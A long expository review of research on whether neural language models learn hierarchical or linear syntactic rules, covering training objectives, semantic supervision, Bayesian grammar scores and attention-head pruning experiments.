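A network can copy a sentence without using any grammar, but grammar helps it predict the sentence from left to right. After "My walrus who doesn't sing", the next word is likely to be "does" or "doesn't" but not "do", because the subject is singular. Linking the coming auxiliary to "walrus", across the relative clause, improves the prediction. Language modeling includes the input sentence in the loss, so an identity pair teaches grammar under that objective, but it may teach little more than copying under sequence-to-sequence training.

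Earlier work on recurrent networks supports the distinction. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on the same collection of news text under different objectives, then trained classifiers to predict each word's supertag from the LSTMs' vectors. A supertag is a detailed category for how a word combines with its neighbors, such as a verb that takes an object on its right and a subject on its left. The table shows the best accuracy for LSTMs trained on five million sentences, with classifiers trained on only 1% of the tagged data.

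| Training | Supertag accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language modeling in both directions | 83% |
| English–German translation | 81% |
| Language modeling from left to right | 74% |
| Copying the sentence | 69% |
| None | 62% |

The copying networks reproduced their input almost perfectly, but their vectors held less information about syntax than the language models' vectors did. When the classifier was trained on all the tagged data, left-to-right language modeling lost its advantage over copying, and both scored about 84%, slightly below an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman found that a classifier trained on that much data can do well by memorizing combinations of neighboring words. The comparison also favors copying, because the copying networks read the sentence in both directions and a supertag often depends on later words.

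Networks trained to translate did almost as well as the best language models, even though translation is a sequence-to-sequence task. The important difference between objectives may therefore be whether a network can produce its output without analyzing the sentence. Mueller and colleagues saw a hint of this in pretrained transformers. Those that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text performed syntactic transformations more consistently than those that had learned to reconstruct the whole sequence. But the two groups also differed in training data and settings, so Mueller and colleagues couldn't attribute the result to the objective.

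Ahuja and colleagues explain their result in terms of simplicity. They argue that once a network needs phrases to predict the statements, it can use them for the hierarchical rule too.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate what this argument requires. Suppose that describing phrase structure takes 300 bits, and that using phrase structure accounts for the statements in the fewest bits overall. Suppose also that the linear rule takes 10 bits to state, and that the hierarchical rule takes 8 bits once phrases are available. Both rules fit the ambiguous questions, so encoding the sentences themselves takes the same number of bits under either rule and can be left out of the comparison.

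| What the description has to cover | Rule | Phrase structure | Rule itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Linear | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| Questions only | Hierarchical | 300 | 8 | 308 |
| Statements and questions | Linear | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Statements and questions | Hierarchical | 300 | 8 | **308** |

If only the questions matter, the linear rule is 298 bits cheaper. Once the statements count too, both descriptions include the 300 bits for phrase structure, and the hierarchical rule is 2 bits cheaper. But if the hierarchical rule took 12 bits to state, the linear rule would still be ahead, by 310 to 312. In general, if phrase structure costs *G* bits and the two rules cost *h* (hierarchical) and *l* (linear), the hierarchical description is longer by

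$$G+h-l \quad\text{for questions only, and}\quad h-l \quad\text{for statements and questions.}$$

Sharing phrase structure removes *G* from the comparison, however large *G* is. This narrows the gap between the rules but reverses it only if *h* is smaller than *l*.

That is a separate claim, and it could be true. In terms of phrases, a statement in these data is a noun phrase, an auxiliary and the rest of the verb phrase. Forming a question means moving that auxiliary in front of the noun phrase. The linear rule would also have to look inside the noun phrase for a relative clause and take the auxiliary from there if it found one. But a transformer might find the first auxiliary with a single attention head, which would make the linear rule very easy to implement. The comparison of objectives doesn't measure how hard either rule is to implement.

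The 310-bit description uses phrases for the statements and the linear rule for questions. Berwick and colleagues had already raised this possibility in the debate about children, and language modeling doesn't rule it out. The hierarchical description looks much shorter than the alternative only if we ignore this possibility and pair the linear rule with a grammar that has no phrases. If such a grammar needed 500 bits for the statements, the totals would be 308 bits with the hierarchical rule and 510 with the linear rule.

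### Where the argument fits and where it doesn't

The probing result fits the argument well, since the language model's vectors contained the word categories that a grammar needs, while the sequence-to-sequence network's vectors mostly didn't. The GRU result fits well too, because the argument depends on what the network has to predict and not on anything specific to transformers.

Prefix language modeling is harder to explain. Its loss leaves out the statement, so by this argument the linear rule should remain simpler. Yet three of five 12-layer networks learned the hierarchical rule perfectly on English questions. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting only the output may sometimes be enough, as long as the network generates it one word at a time. But sequence-to-sequence networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule, even though they also generate their output one word at a time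 and have the same words in the loss.

The direction of attention on the input also mattered. With attention in both directions, prefix language modeling failed on English questions, German questions and passives, although its loss covered the same words as in the causal version. How the network processes the statement must therefore contribute to the result. One possibility is that a causal network uses the same layers in the same way for input and output, so anything it learns about sentences while producing copies also affects how it processes statements. A sequence-to-sequence network, by contrast, has a separate encoder for the input. No one has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the result depends partly on architecture.

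The runs also stopped at 300,000 steps, so a network that still followed the linear rule at that point might have switched later. Hidajat and colleagues' account of grokking implies such a delay when the loss leaves out the statement. On that account, the objective would affect how quickly the network finds the hierarchical rule, even if it doesn't affect which rule is simpler.

### Training on meanings

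If having to analyze the sentence is what leads a network to learn the hierarchical rule, a sequence-to-sequence network should also learn it when its output requires such an analysis. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, tested this by adding meanings to the training data. Their basic data set, "form alone", had 50,000 identity pairs and 50,000 ambiguous questions. "Form and meaning" added a logical formula for every input sentence. For "the newt does sleep", the formula is Sleep(ι*x*.Newt(*x*)), where ι*x* means "the *x* such that". The formulas treat "newt" and "newts" alike, so they contain no direct information about agreement.

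They first used Petty and Frank's three-layer design with early stopping and trained each network ten times. All the networks formed new ambiguous questions perfectly. On the generalization set, networks trained on form alone chose the hierarchical option for 5% of sentences, and networks trained on form and meaning chose it for 60%.

They then trained larger networks for 300,000 steps under both objectives. With form alone, language models tended to shift to the hierarchical rule late in training, but some seeds ended up following it perfectly while others had only a slight preference for it. Sequence-to-sequence networks stayed below 50% even after 100,000 steps. With meanings added, language models generalized hierarchically much sooner and with less variation, and sequence-to-sequence networks mostly stayed above 75% after only 10,000 steps. So language modeling isn't necessary for hierarchical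 generalization if producing the output requires information about how the sentence fits together.

Yedetore and Kim found that their results differed from Murty and colleagues' because of the random seeds. All ten seeds that Murty and colleagues reported shifted toward the hierarchical rule, but they had left out a few that consistently followed the linear one. Their reported average of a little under 90% for questions is therefore probably too high.

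The order of symbols in the formulas might have revealed which auxiliary comes first in the question. In the formula for "the newts who do fly don't see the yak", the negation sign for "don't" comes first, as "don't" does in the question. Yedetore and Kim therefore removed negation, distinguished the auxiliaries by tense instead, and put the symbol for the main auxiliary's tense at the end of the formula. Adding meanings still strengthened the preference for the hierarchical rule under both objectives.

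With form alone, this change of auxiliaries made the hierarchical rule less common. Four of ten language models preferred it, and the other six preferred the linear rule. The new data included "did", which has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so the data probably contained less evidence from agreement.

Yedetore and Kim also replaced the translation task with simpler ones to find out which part of it helped.

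| Added task, for "the newt does sleep" | Language modeling | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the sentence into a formula | Hierarchical, early and consistently | Mostly above 75% |
| Copy the formula | No better than form alone | No better than form alone |
| Mark the main auxiliary: "the newt (does) sleep" | Hierarchical, early and consistently | Linear |
| Mark the main verb: "the newt does (sleep)" | Often hierarchical, but varies by seed | Linear |
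| Bracket every phrase | Often hierarchical, but varies by seed | Linear |

Copying formulas didn't help even under language modeling, where the network had to predict each formula symbol by symbol. The formulas have their own hierarchical structure, so learning to predict structured sequences isn't enough. The network can share structure between tasks only if that structure applies to the sentences it turns into questions.

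The bracketing result is hard to reconcile with the shared-structure argument. A sequence-to-sequence network that writes out the full parse of a sentence should already represent phrases, so the hierarchical rule should take few extra bits to state, yet the network followed the linear rule. The linear rule may still take fewer bits, as in the example where the hierarchical rule takes 12. Or the network may have learned bracketing and question formation separately, without sharing any structure between them.

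Only one of these simpler tasks, marking the main auxiliary, clearly helped language models. Yedetore and Kim therefore suspected that ordinary language models learn the hierarchical rule because agreement makes them identify the main auxiliary. To test this, they removed all plural nouns and plural auxiliaries, so that the only auxiliaries left were "does" and "doesn't". The questions were as ambiguous as before, but the form of the auxiliary no longer depended on the subject. Eight of ten language models trained on form alone followed the linear rule completely from step 50,000 onward. The other two ended at 43% and 67%. Networks that also learned meanings still generalized hierarchically.

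This is a problem for the broad version of the simplicity explanation, in which grammars with phrases are shorter because sentences reuse the same kinds of phrase. The singular-only statements still have the same kinds of noun phrase before and after the verb, so a phrase-structure grammar can still save space by describing them once. That saving apparently didn't lead most of the networks to adopt the hierarchical rule. Agreement favors hierarchy more specifically, because a network that relied on the nearest noun would often predict the wrong auxiliary in the statement. Yedetore and Kim didn't calculate description lengths, so it's unclear whether the hierarchical description was no longer the shorter one without agreement, or was still shorter and the networks didn't follow it.

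## 2024 to 2025: scoring the two grammars for simplicity

Researchers can calculate whether the hierarchical description of a data set is shorter than the linear one, at least for grammars written out as rules. In the most direct test of the simplicity explanation so far, Ahuja and colleagues did this for simple agreement, the task in which a network continues "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". They scored a hierarchical and a linear grammar on the same training sentences, then checked whether transformers trained on those sentences followed the higher-scoring grammar.

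Ahuja and colleagues chose simple agreement because each example is a single sentence. An example of question formation is a pair of sentences, so its grammar would have to generate a statement and the matching question together. They left grammars of this kind, which do exist, to future work, so their scores don't cover question formation, the task that started the debate.

### Writing the grammars

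The method has five steps:

1. Write a context-free grammar in which every verb agrees with its subject, and a regular grammar in which every verb agrees with the most recent noun.
2. List the sentence types that each grammar generates. The types that both generate are ambiguous, and they become the training set.
3. Score each grammar on the training types with the method of Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), which adds a log prior for simplicity to a log likelihood for fit.
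4. Train transformers on sentences of the same types.
5. Test the transformers on types that only one of the grammars generates.

Ahuja and colleagues scored a small and a large pair of grammars for simplicity. Each small grammar generates 18 sentence types, 12 of which are common to both. The inventory below matches the published counts. Each row covers six sentence types, which combine a singular or plural first noun with one of three endings (an intransitive verb, or a transitive verb with a singular or plural object).

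| Subject and agreement | Example | Types | Generated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noun | "my zebra swims" | 6 | Both |
| Two nouns of the same number | "my zebra by the yak swims" | 6 | Both |
| Nouns differ, verb agrees with the first | "my zebra by the yaks swims" | 6 | Context-free grammar |
| Nouns differ, verb agrees with the second | "my zebra by the yaks swim" | 6 | Regular grammar |

The large grammars also allow relative clauses on the subject and the object. Each generates 180 types, and 120 are common to both.

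The small grammars are about the same size. The context-free one has 15 nonterminals and 21 rules, and the regular one has 14 nonterminals and 22 rules. Adding relative clauses increases the context-free grammar to 25 nonterminals and 38 rules, but it increases the regular grammar to 41 nonterminals and 63 rules. Perfors and colleagues had found the same duplication in grammars for speech to children.

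Before scoring each grammar, Ahuja and colleagues adjusted its rule probabilities to make the training types as likely as possible. They also scored a flat grammar, which lists the training types, and a one-state grammar, in which any word category can follow any other.

The researchers generated 50,000 sentences for the transformers from each set of types. For each sentence, they picked a type at random and filled in words, such as "the", "our" or "my" for a determiner.

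### The scores

The scores are again natural logarithms, with the best posterior for each set in bold.

| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Likelihood | Posterior | 12 types: prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
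| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

On the large set, the regular grammar fits the data better by 23 units, but the context-free grammar is simpler by 252, so the context-free grammar scores better overall by 229. On the small set, the context-free grammar scores better than the regular grammar by only 17, and the one-state grammar scores better than both.

The likelihoods for the small set are easy to check by hand. The context-free grammar chooses the number of the subject (two options), whether to add a prepositional phrase (two) and the ending (three). If it splits each choice evenly, every one-noun type has a probability of 1/12. With a prepositional phrase, it also chooses the number of the second noun, so every two-noun type has a probability of 1/24. The log likelihood of the 12 training types is then

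$$6\ln\tfrac{1}{12}+6\ln\tfrac{1}{24}\approx -34.0$$

which matches the table. The probabilities of the training types add up to only 3/4. The remaining quarter goes to sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims", which are exactly the ones in the generalization set.

The flat grammar gives each training type a probability of 1/12 and all other sentences a probability of zero, so its log likelihood is −29.8. The context-free grammar's log likelihood is about 4 units lower because it generalizes, giving some probability to sentences that never appear in training.

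The regular grammar fits the training set as well as the flat one, to the nearest unit, so it must assign no more than about 6% of its probability to sentences outside that set. It could do this by using different nonterminals after singular and plural first nouns, so that the second noun nearly always has the same number as the first. After fitting, the grammar therefore assigns little probability to the linear sentences that Ahuja and colleagues wrote it to generate.

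The one-state grammar does well on the small set because it is very simple, and with only 12 short sentence types the penalty for its poor fit is too small to outweigh that simplicity. Perfors and colleagues, whose one-state grammar also won on two of their smaller sets, explain that it still captures how common each word category is, which helps when there is little data.

### What the transformers learned

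After training on the 120 types, the transformers chose the hierarchical form of the main verb almost 100% of the time. They also gave hierarchical test sentences a much higher probability than linear ones. After training on the 12 types, they chose the hierarchical form about 50% of the time and gave the two kinds of sentence similar probabilities.

The first-noun shortcut would also score 100% on the main verb, but it would score 33% on Ahuja and colleagues' test of all the verbs. The networks trained on the large set did substantially better than 33%. The test couldn't detect the shortcut on the small set, because every sentence there has one verb, and its subject is always the first noun.

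Ahuja and colleagues conclude that transformers generalize in line with the simplest grammar, by which they mean the one with the highest posterior. The scores match the networks' behavior on the large set. The method as they first describe it compares only the context-free and regular grammars, and the context-free grammar scores higher on both sets. The networks trained on the small set, which has 12 types, should therefore have followed the hierarchical rule too, but they didn't. The scores match their behavior only if the comparison also includes the one-state grammar.

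Even then, the match may be superficial. In a one-state grammar, a verb's form doesn't depend on any earlier word, so "swims" and "swim" are equally likely after "my zebra by the yaks", which predicts the observed 50%. But they are also equally likely after "my zebra", so a network that followed this grammar would also get half of the ambiguous sentences wrong. Ahuja and colleagues don't report accuracy on new ambiguous sentences for the small set. Still, a transformer that has seen each type thousands of times has almost certainly learned to produce "my zebra swims".

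Memorization seems a better explanation. A network that had memorized the 12 types would get familiar sentences right but have no basis for choosing a verb in unfamiliar ones. Qin and colleagues found this kind of behavior on question formation when the training data contained very few sentence structures. But the flat grammar, which represents memorization, has the lowest posterior of the four on the small set.

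Network depth also affected which rule the transformers followed. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 12 layers on the small set, and none preferred the hierarchical rule. Those with two layers scored around 0%, meaning they followed the linear rule, while those with more than four layers had no preference. All trained on the same sentence types, so the grammar scores were the same and can't explain the difference.

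### Shorter grammars and other priors

Hand-written grammars may contain unnecessary rules, and a grammar's score is informative only if the grammar is a good one of its kind. Ahuja and colleagues therefore tried to shorten their grammars with a method that Perfors and colleagues had also used. The method considers every way of merging two nonterminals into one, keeps the merge that raises the posterior most, and repeats until no merge raises it.

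| Minimized grammar | 120 types: prior | Likelihood | Posterior | 12 types: prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −345 | −639 | **−984** | −112 | −42 | **−155** |
| Regular | −393 | −658 | −1,051 | −125 | −34 | −159 |

On the large set, the context-free grammar still has the higher posterior, at −984 compared with −1,051 for the regular grammar. The text of the appendix describes it as lower, but this must be a slip, because the priors and likelihoods add up to those totals.

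However, merging shrank the lead from 229 to 67. It improved the context-free grammar by 22 units and the regular grammar by 184, so most of the original lead came from a regular grammar that was longer than it had to be. The search accepts only merges that immediately improve the score, so it can miss better grammars that require making the score worse first. A lead of 67 is still large, making the context-free grammar e⁶⁷ times more probable, but a better regular grammar no longer seems out of reach.

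On the small set, the minimized context-free grammar scores highest, but it no longer follows the hierarchical rule, because it generates the linear sentences too. Merging may have removed agreement altogether, so that any verb could be singular or plural. That would lower the log likelihood by 12 ln 2, or 8.3 units, and the actual drop was about 8. If so, the grammar would also accept "my zebra swim", as the one-state grammar does.

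The minimized regular grammar comes second at −159, ahead of the one-state grammar at −172. Ahuja and colleagues mention only the small context-free grammar as losing its original rule, so the regular one presumably still follows the linear rule. If so, the linear grammar scores best among the grammars for the small set that follow either rule. This fits the two-layer transformers, but not the deeper ones.

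Since the choice of prior is subjective, Ahuja and colleagues also varied its penalties for each additional nonterminal and each additional rule. They tried seven values for each penalty, or 49 combinations. The values ranged from about 0.01 to 4.6 units, compared with 0.69 in the main analysis. On the large set, the context-free grammar scored better than the regular one in every combination, before and after merging. On the small set, the one-state grammar always scored better than the hand-written context-free one.

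These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one arbitrary penalty. But none of them changed the weight of the whole prior relative to the likelihood, and the result is much more sensitive to that weight.

### Counting each type more than once

The scores count each sentence type once, while the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each type in the large set. Ahuja and colleagues don't calculate how the scores would change if each type counted more than once, but their published scores are enough to work this out.

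Suppose that each type occurs *k* times. The best probabilities for a grammar's rules stay the same, and so does its prior, but its log likelihood is *k* times as large:

$$\text{log posterior}(k)=\text{log prior}+k\times\text{log likelihood}$$

Sentences of the same type differ in their words, but the program fills in words by category. Encoding the words takes the same number of bits under every grammar, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

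A grammar that fits better but is more complex takes the lead once *k* exceeds the difference in priors divided by the difference in likelihoods. On the large set, the regular grammar overtakes the context-free one at about

$$k=\frac{619-367}{639-616}=\frac{252}{23}\approx 11$$

The flat grammar overtakes the regular one at 3,948/42, or about 94.

| Sentences per type (*k*) | Context-free | Regular | Flat | One-state |
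|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−1,006** | −1,235 | −5,141 | −2,355 |
| 11 | −7,396 | **−7,395** | −10,881 | −25,325 |
| 94 | −60,433 | **−58,523** | **−58,523** | −215,976 |
| 417 | −266,830 | −257,491 | **−243,925** | −957,907 |

If every training sentence counted in full, a memorized list would be the best of the four grammars for the large set. The context-free grammar would rank third, even though the transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

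On the small set, the one-state grammar loses its lead once *k* reaches 2, where it scores −293 and the context-free grammar scores −237. An ideal learner choosing among the four hand-written grammars would then follow the hierarchical rule, but the transformers had no preference. The regular grammar takes the lead at about *k* = 6. The actual corpus has about 4,167 sentences per type.

On the large set, the minimized context-free grammar is both simpler than the minimized regular grammar and a better fit, so it scores better for any *k*. Merging made the regular grammar simpler by 226 units but worsened its fit by 42 units of likelihood, which improves its overall score only while *k* is below about 6. Above that, the hand-written regular grammar scores better than the minimized one, and from about *k* = 12 it also scores better than the minimized context-free grammar.

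The same calculation gives an even earlier reversal for the speech to children. At the level that includes all 2,336 types, Perfors and colleagues' best regular grammar overtakes their best context-free grammar at *k* = 2, both for the hand-written grammars and for the ones they improved by merging. The recordings average about nine sentences per type, well above 2.

The reversals happen because the context-free grammar generalizes. It gives probability to sentences that the experimenters deliberately left out of the training set, and each repetition of the training types makes the absence of those sentences more surprising. With enough repetitions, the best possible grammar, whether or not it is among those compared, gives no probability to anything outside the training set. Such a grammar follows neither rule on new sentence types.

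A Bayesian account of the result on the large set therefore has to give repeated sentences much less weight than first occurrences. Perfors and colleagues defended counting each sentence type only once by arguing that people retrieve familiar sentences from memory, but that argument doesn't apply to a network whose training loss includes every repetition.

A possible reason for such a discount comes from a different set of experiments. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on several kinds of prediction problem. In one, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the network has to predict the next ball. It can memorize the *D* urns and work out which one it is seeing, or it can estimate the proportions of any urn from the balls drawn so far. Wurgaft and colleagues model the log odds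 of the memorizing strategy over the general one as

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here *N* is the amount of training and Δ*L* is how much better the memorizing strategy predicts the training sequences. *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies. The researchers estimate these by compressing the code and data for each strategy, and fit *α*, *β* and *γ* to the networks' behavior.

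The formula has the same structure as a grammar score, except that *N* has an exponent below 1, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Wurgaft and colleagues derive this from the fact that a network's loss usually falls more and more slowly during training. If repetitions of a sentence type were discounted the same way, with *k* replaced by *k*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, 417 repetitions would count as fewer than 11 whenever 1−*α* is below about 0.4. Nobody has measured this exponent for simple agreement.

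A discount would only delay the reversal. In the urn experiments, networks with a moderate number of urns started with the general strategy and later switched to memorizing. More evidence should likewise move a network trained on the 120 types away from the context-free grammar. But in Murty and colleagues' experiments on questions and tense, longer training made networks more hierarchical.

### How much two data sets can establish

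The two data sets differ in more than their scores. The large one has ten times as many sentence types, a tenth as many sentences per type, and relative clauses, which the small one lacks. Any of these differences could explain why only the transformers trained on the large set learned the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues attribute hierarchical learning to center-embedded sentences, which only the large set contains.

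Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation. They compare the transformers with an ideal learner and don't claim that the networks contain anything like the winning grammar. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which transformers did learn the grammar that had generated their training data, but haven't tested this in their own networks. The scores also don't explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule late in training on some tasks, or why runs with different seeds can produce different rules.

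Another difficulty is that the experiment changes two things at once. The hierarchical rule always comes with a context-free grammar, and the linear rule with a regular one. Yet phrases are compatible with either rule, as these two ways of building a singular noun phrase illustrate:

```
Hierarchical:  NP_sg → NP_sg PP
Linear:        NP_sg → NP PP_sg
```

In the hierarchical version, adding a prepositional phrase to "my zebra" leaves the whole phrase singular. In the linear version, the whole phrase takes its number from the prepositional phrase, so "my zebra by the yaks" is plural and takes the verb "swim". The linear version therefore needs separate symbols for singular and plural prepositional phrases, which make the grammar longer, but probably by far less than the 252 units that separate the two hand-written grammars.

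On the small set, a linear grammar with phrases could be very short. The single rule S → NP prep S treats "the yaks swim" as a sentence inside "my zebra by the yaks swim", so the verb agrees with the nearest noun.

Ahuja and colleagues scored no grammar of this kind, so their result mainly measures how much phrase structure shortens the description of the sentences. It doesn't establish that the hierarchical rule is the simpler one to add once a learner has phrases. Berwick and colleagues had asked for this comparison in the debate about children, and the simplicity argument for question formation also depends on it. The comparison would also avoid much of the problem with counting, because two grammars that differ only in their agreement rule can fit the ambiguous sentences about equally well, and then the number of repetitions doesn't affect which one scores better.

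The prior is a further assumption, because it measures the complexity of rules written as a grammar, not of a transformer's weights, so later studies measured complexity on the networks themselves. Results on the small set already suggest that the network matters, since two-layer transformers followed the linear rule and deeper ones didn't. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening part of each layer made their transformers memorize more, and they could reproduce this in their model only by reducing the penalty for complexity. A single prior over written grammars can't represent these differences between networks.

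Their study also gives an example of a more demanding test. They fitted the three free parameters to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs for other combinations. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions. For the urn problem, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97. Their model also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorizing would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

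Researchers could run a similar test on simple agreement by varying the number of sentence types between 12 and 120 while keeping relative clauses in every set. After fixing how much each repetition counts, they could calculate the number of types at which the hierarchical grammar should start to score better, then check whether transformers of different depths change their behavior at that number. With only two data sets, a simplicity score and a plain count of sentence types lead to the same prediction.

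## 2024 to 2025: both rules found inside one network

To find out how transformers arrive at their answers, Ahuja and colleagues searched inside trained networks for smaller networks that follow only one rule. In networks trained on ambiguous data, they found a part that follows the hierarchical rule and a part that follows the linear rule. Other measures couldn't separate these parts, because grammar scores describe the training data, test scores describe a network's answers, and Murty and colleagues' earlier tree-structuredness score treated each network's computation as a whole.

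### Switching off attention heads

The method is called pruning. The standard model for question formation has 48 attention heads, and Ahuja and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each one. They freeze all the original weights and train only the gates, to minimize

$$L(g)=L_{\text{aux}}(g)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert_0$$

Here $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss on the first auxiliary of the question, $\lVert g\rVert_0$ is the number of open gates, and *λ* sets the penalty for each open gate. Training works by small adjustments, which can't lower a whole number like $\lVert g\rVert_0$, so during pruning each gate's value is random and training adjusts its distribution. By the end, every gate is either fully open or fully closed. A closed gate replaces its head's output with zeros, and if all eight gates in a layer close, the layer's input passes through unchanged. The heads with open gates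 form a subnetwork.

The data used for pruning determine which subnetwork the method looks for. Ahuja and colleagues made three choices, which gave these results for a network at step 15,000, before it had shifted to the hierarchical rule:

| Gates trained to | Accuracy on the generalization set |
|---|---|
| No pruning (full network) | 30% |
| Predict the ambiguous training questions | 23% |
| Predict 100 examples from the generalization set | 100% |
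| Predict the training questions but get the 100 examples wrong | 0% |

Pruning on the training questions removed about 80% of the heads without reducing in-distribution accuracy. The subnetwork in the last row also scored 100% in distribution, so Ahuja and colleagues identify it with the linear rule. However, its score of 0% shows only that it never chose the main auxiliary, and the pruning loss rewards any of the three others. Tense reinflection avoids this problem because a present-tense verb has only two forms. For that task, the researchers trained the gates directly on the linear rule's answers and again found a subnetwork for each rule. They also found both kinds of subnetwork for simple agreement.

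To see when the subnetworks appear, they repeated the pruning on copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. They could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Apart from some early instability, they could find both until the end of training, even as the full network moved toward the hierarchical rule.

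If pruning finds mechanisms that the network already has, the mechanism for the hierarchical rule exists long before the network reliably follows that rule. Most of the delay in structural grokking is then the time this mechanism takes to outweigh the linear one, and a theory of the delay has to explain that shift.

### Does pruning find a mechanism or build one?

Pruning is a form of training, and here it uses examples deliberately left out of the original training. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a large enough random transformer can be pruned to approximate any smaller transformer. A subnetwork that follows a rule is therefore not necessarily evidence that the full network had learned that rule.

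The danger is greatest when pruning can remove individual weights. Partly for this reason, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, remove whole attention heads, as Ahuja and colleagues do. Forty-eight gates allow 2⁴⁸ subnetworks, so the choice of gates can carry at most 48 bits. Memorizing the answers to 100 independent choices between two auxiliaries would take 100 bits. The hierarchical subnetwork also gets the rest of the generalization set right, so it must be applying some rule.

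But 48 bits may be enough to assemble a rule from existing parts. In the invented example used earlier to compare training objectives, the hierarchical rule took only 8 bits once phrases were available. A network that has learned agreement from statements might already have everything it needs to find the main auxiliary, but not use this to form questions. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks, for instance, encoded the main auxiliary even when they fronted the first auxiliary.

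In one of two kinds of control, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and all three pruning procedures failed. This shows that the gates can't build either rule from random weights, but they might still assemble one from learned parts.

In the second control, the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the usual 100,000 training examples. The full network generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps. The researchers could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of pruning settings. The lowest score they reached on the generalization set was 25%, the same as guessing among four auxiliaries.

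Adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule had the opposite effect. The full network settled at 0%, and pruning found no subnetwork that scored 100% both in distribution and on the generalization set. Later in training, some subnetworks did better on the generalization set, but they did very badly on ordinary questions.

This last result is the best evidence against assembly. The network still had to predict the copied statements, including center-embedded ones, so training still encouraged it to learn about agreement and phrases. If pruning could turn that knowledge into the hierarchical rule for questions, it should have succeeded here too. So the hierarchical subnetwork in the ambiguous case probably reflects something the network learned about questions. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, and the 128 combinations covered only the search for the linear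 subnetwork.

The number of attention heads also affects whether pruning finds the two subnetworks. With 4 or 16 heads per layer, it again found both, but with one head per layer, it found neither on average. The full one-head networks still averaged about 70% on the generalization set, compared with 60% for those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this result.

This pruning method may be too coarse for these networks. Six layers with one head each have six gates and only 64 possible subnetworks, and closing a gate removes an entire layer, including any part that both rules depend on. So the two rules might have separate mechanisms that this kind of pruning can't isolate. Either way, a network can generalize hierarchically without containing two sets of heads that pruning can separate.

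### Why the losing rule survives

The more complex rule is still in the network 290,000 steps later, which is odd if training selects the simpler one. A network with both rules should take more bits to describe than a network with only one, so training doesn't reduce the network to its shortest form. Simplicity may still explain the network's answers, but the explanation then has to account for how much each rule contributes to them.

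Selecting a rule means using it and ignoring the other. Weighting two rules means combining their predictions:

$$p(\text{auxiliary})=w\,p_{\text{hier}}(\text{auxiliary})+(1-w)\,p_{\text{lin}}(\text{auxiliary})$$

An ideal Bayesian learner averages the predictions of the two rules, with the weight *w* on the hierarchical rule equal to that rule's posterior probability. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and general strategies.

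When one hypothesis is far ahead, weighting the hypotheses gives almost the same result as selecting the best one. The hand-written context-free grammar for simple agreement led the regular one by 229 units, which would give the regular grammar a weight of about e⁻²²⁹. A learner with those weights could keep the linear rule without it ever affecting an answer.

The network at step 15,000 fits neither description well. If it gave the hierarchical rule the same weight on every sentence and output the most probable auxiliary, it would follow whichever rule had more weight and score close to 0% or 100%. A score of 30% suggests that the weight varies from sentence to sentence, which a single posterior for the whole data set doesn't predict. The probabilities of the two auxiliaries on each sentence would show this more directly than accuracy does.

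A simpler explanation is that the linear rule survives because nothing in training removes it. Both rules give the right answer to every ambiguous question, so the prediction loss doesn't penalize the linear one. Like Qin and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues trained with Adam, so there was probably no weight decay to shrink unused weights. The surviving mechanism might also help explain why models trained from some seeds keep switching between the rules, since a small change in the balance between the two would bring the linear rule back.

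Alternatively, the winning rule may depend on parts of the losing one. Bhaskar and colleagues found this kind of dependence in BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut, answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words, fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". As in structural grokking, accuracy on such pairs rose long after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off.

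They pruned the same trained network with 12 random seeds. When they removed half of its components, the subnetworks' in-distribution accuracy stayed within about 3 points of the full network's, but their accuracy on one type of difficult pair ranged from 4% to 50%. When they removed 70%, nearly all the subnetworks relied on the shortcut. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, and several of these attended to words that occur in both sentences.

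Switching off three of those heads reduced accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the president from 87% to 4%, while in-distribution accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. If the heads served only the shortcut, removing them should have made the network more reliable. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes by adding heads that build on the shortcut's output. They call the nine shared heads the heuristic core.

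In question formation, the linear subnetwork appears before the hierarchical one, which fits this account. But learning the hierarchical rule can't require a complete linear mechanism, since networks trained with the extra hierarchical examples learned the rule without forming a linear subnetwork that pruning could find.

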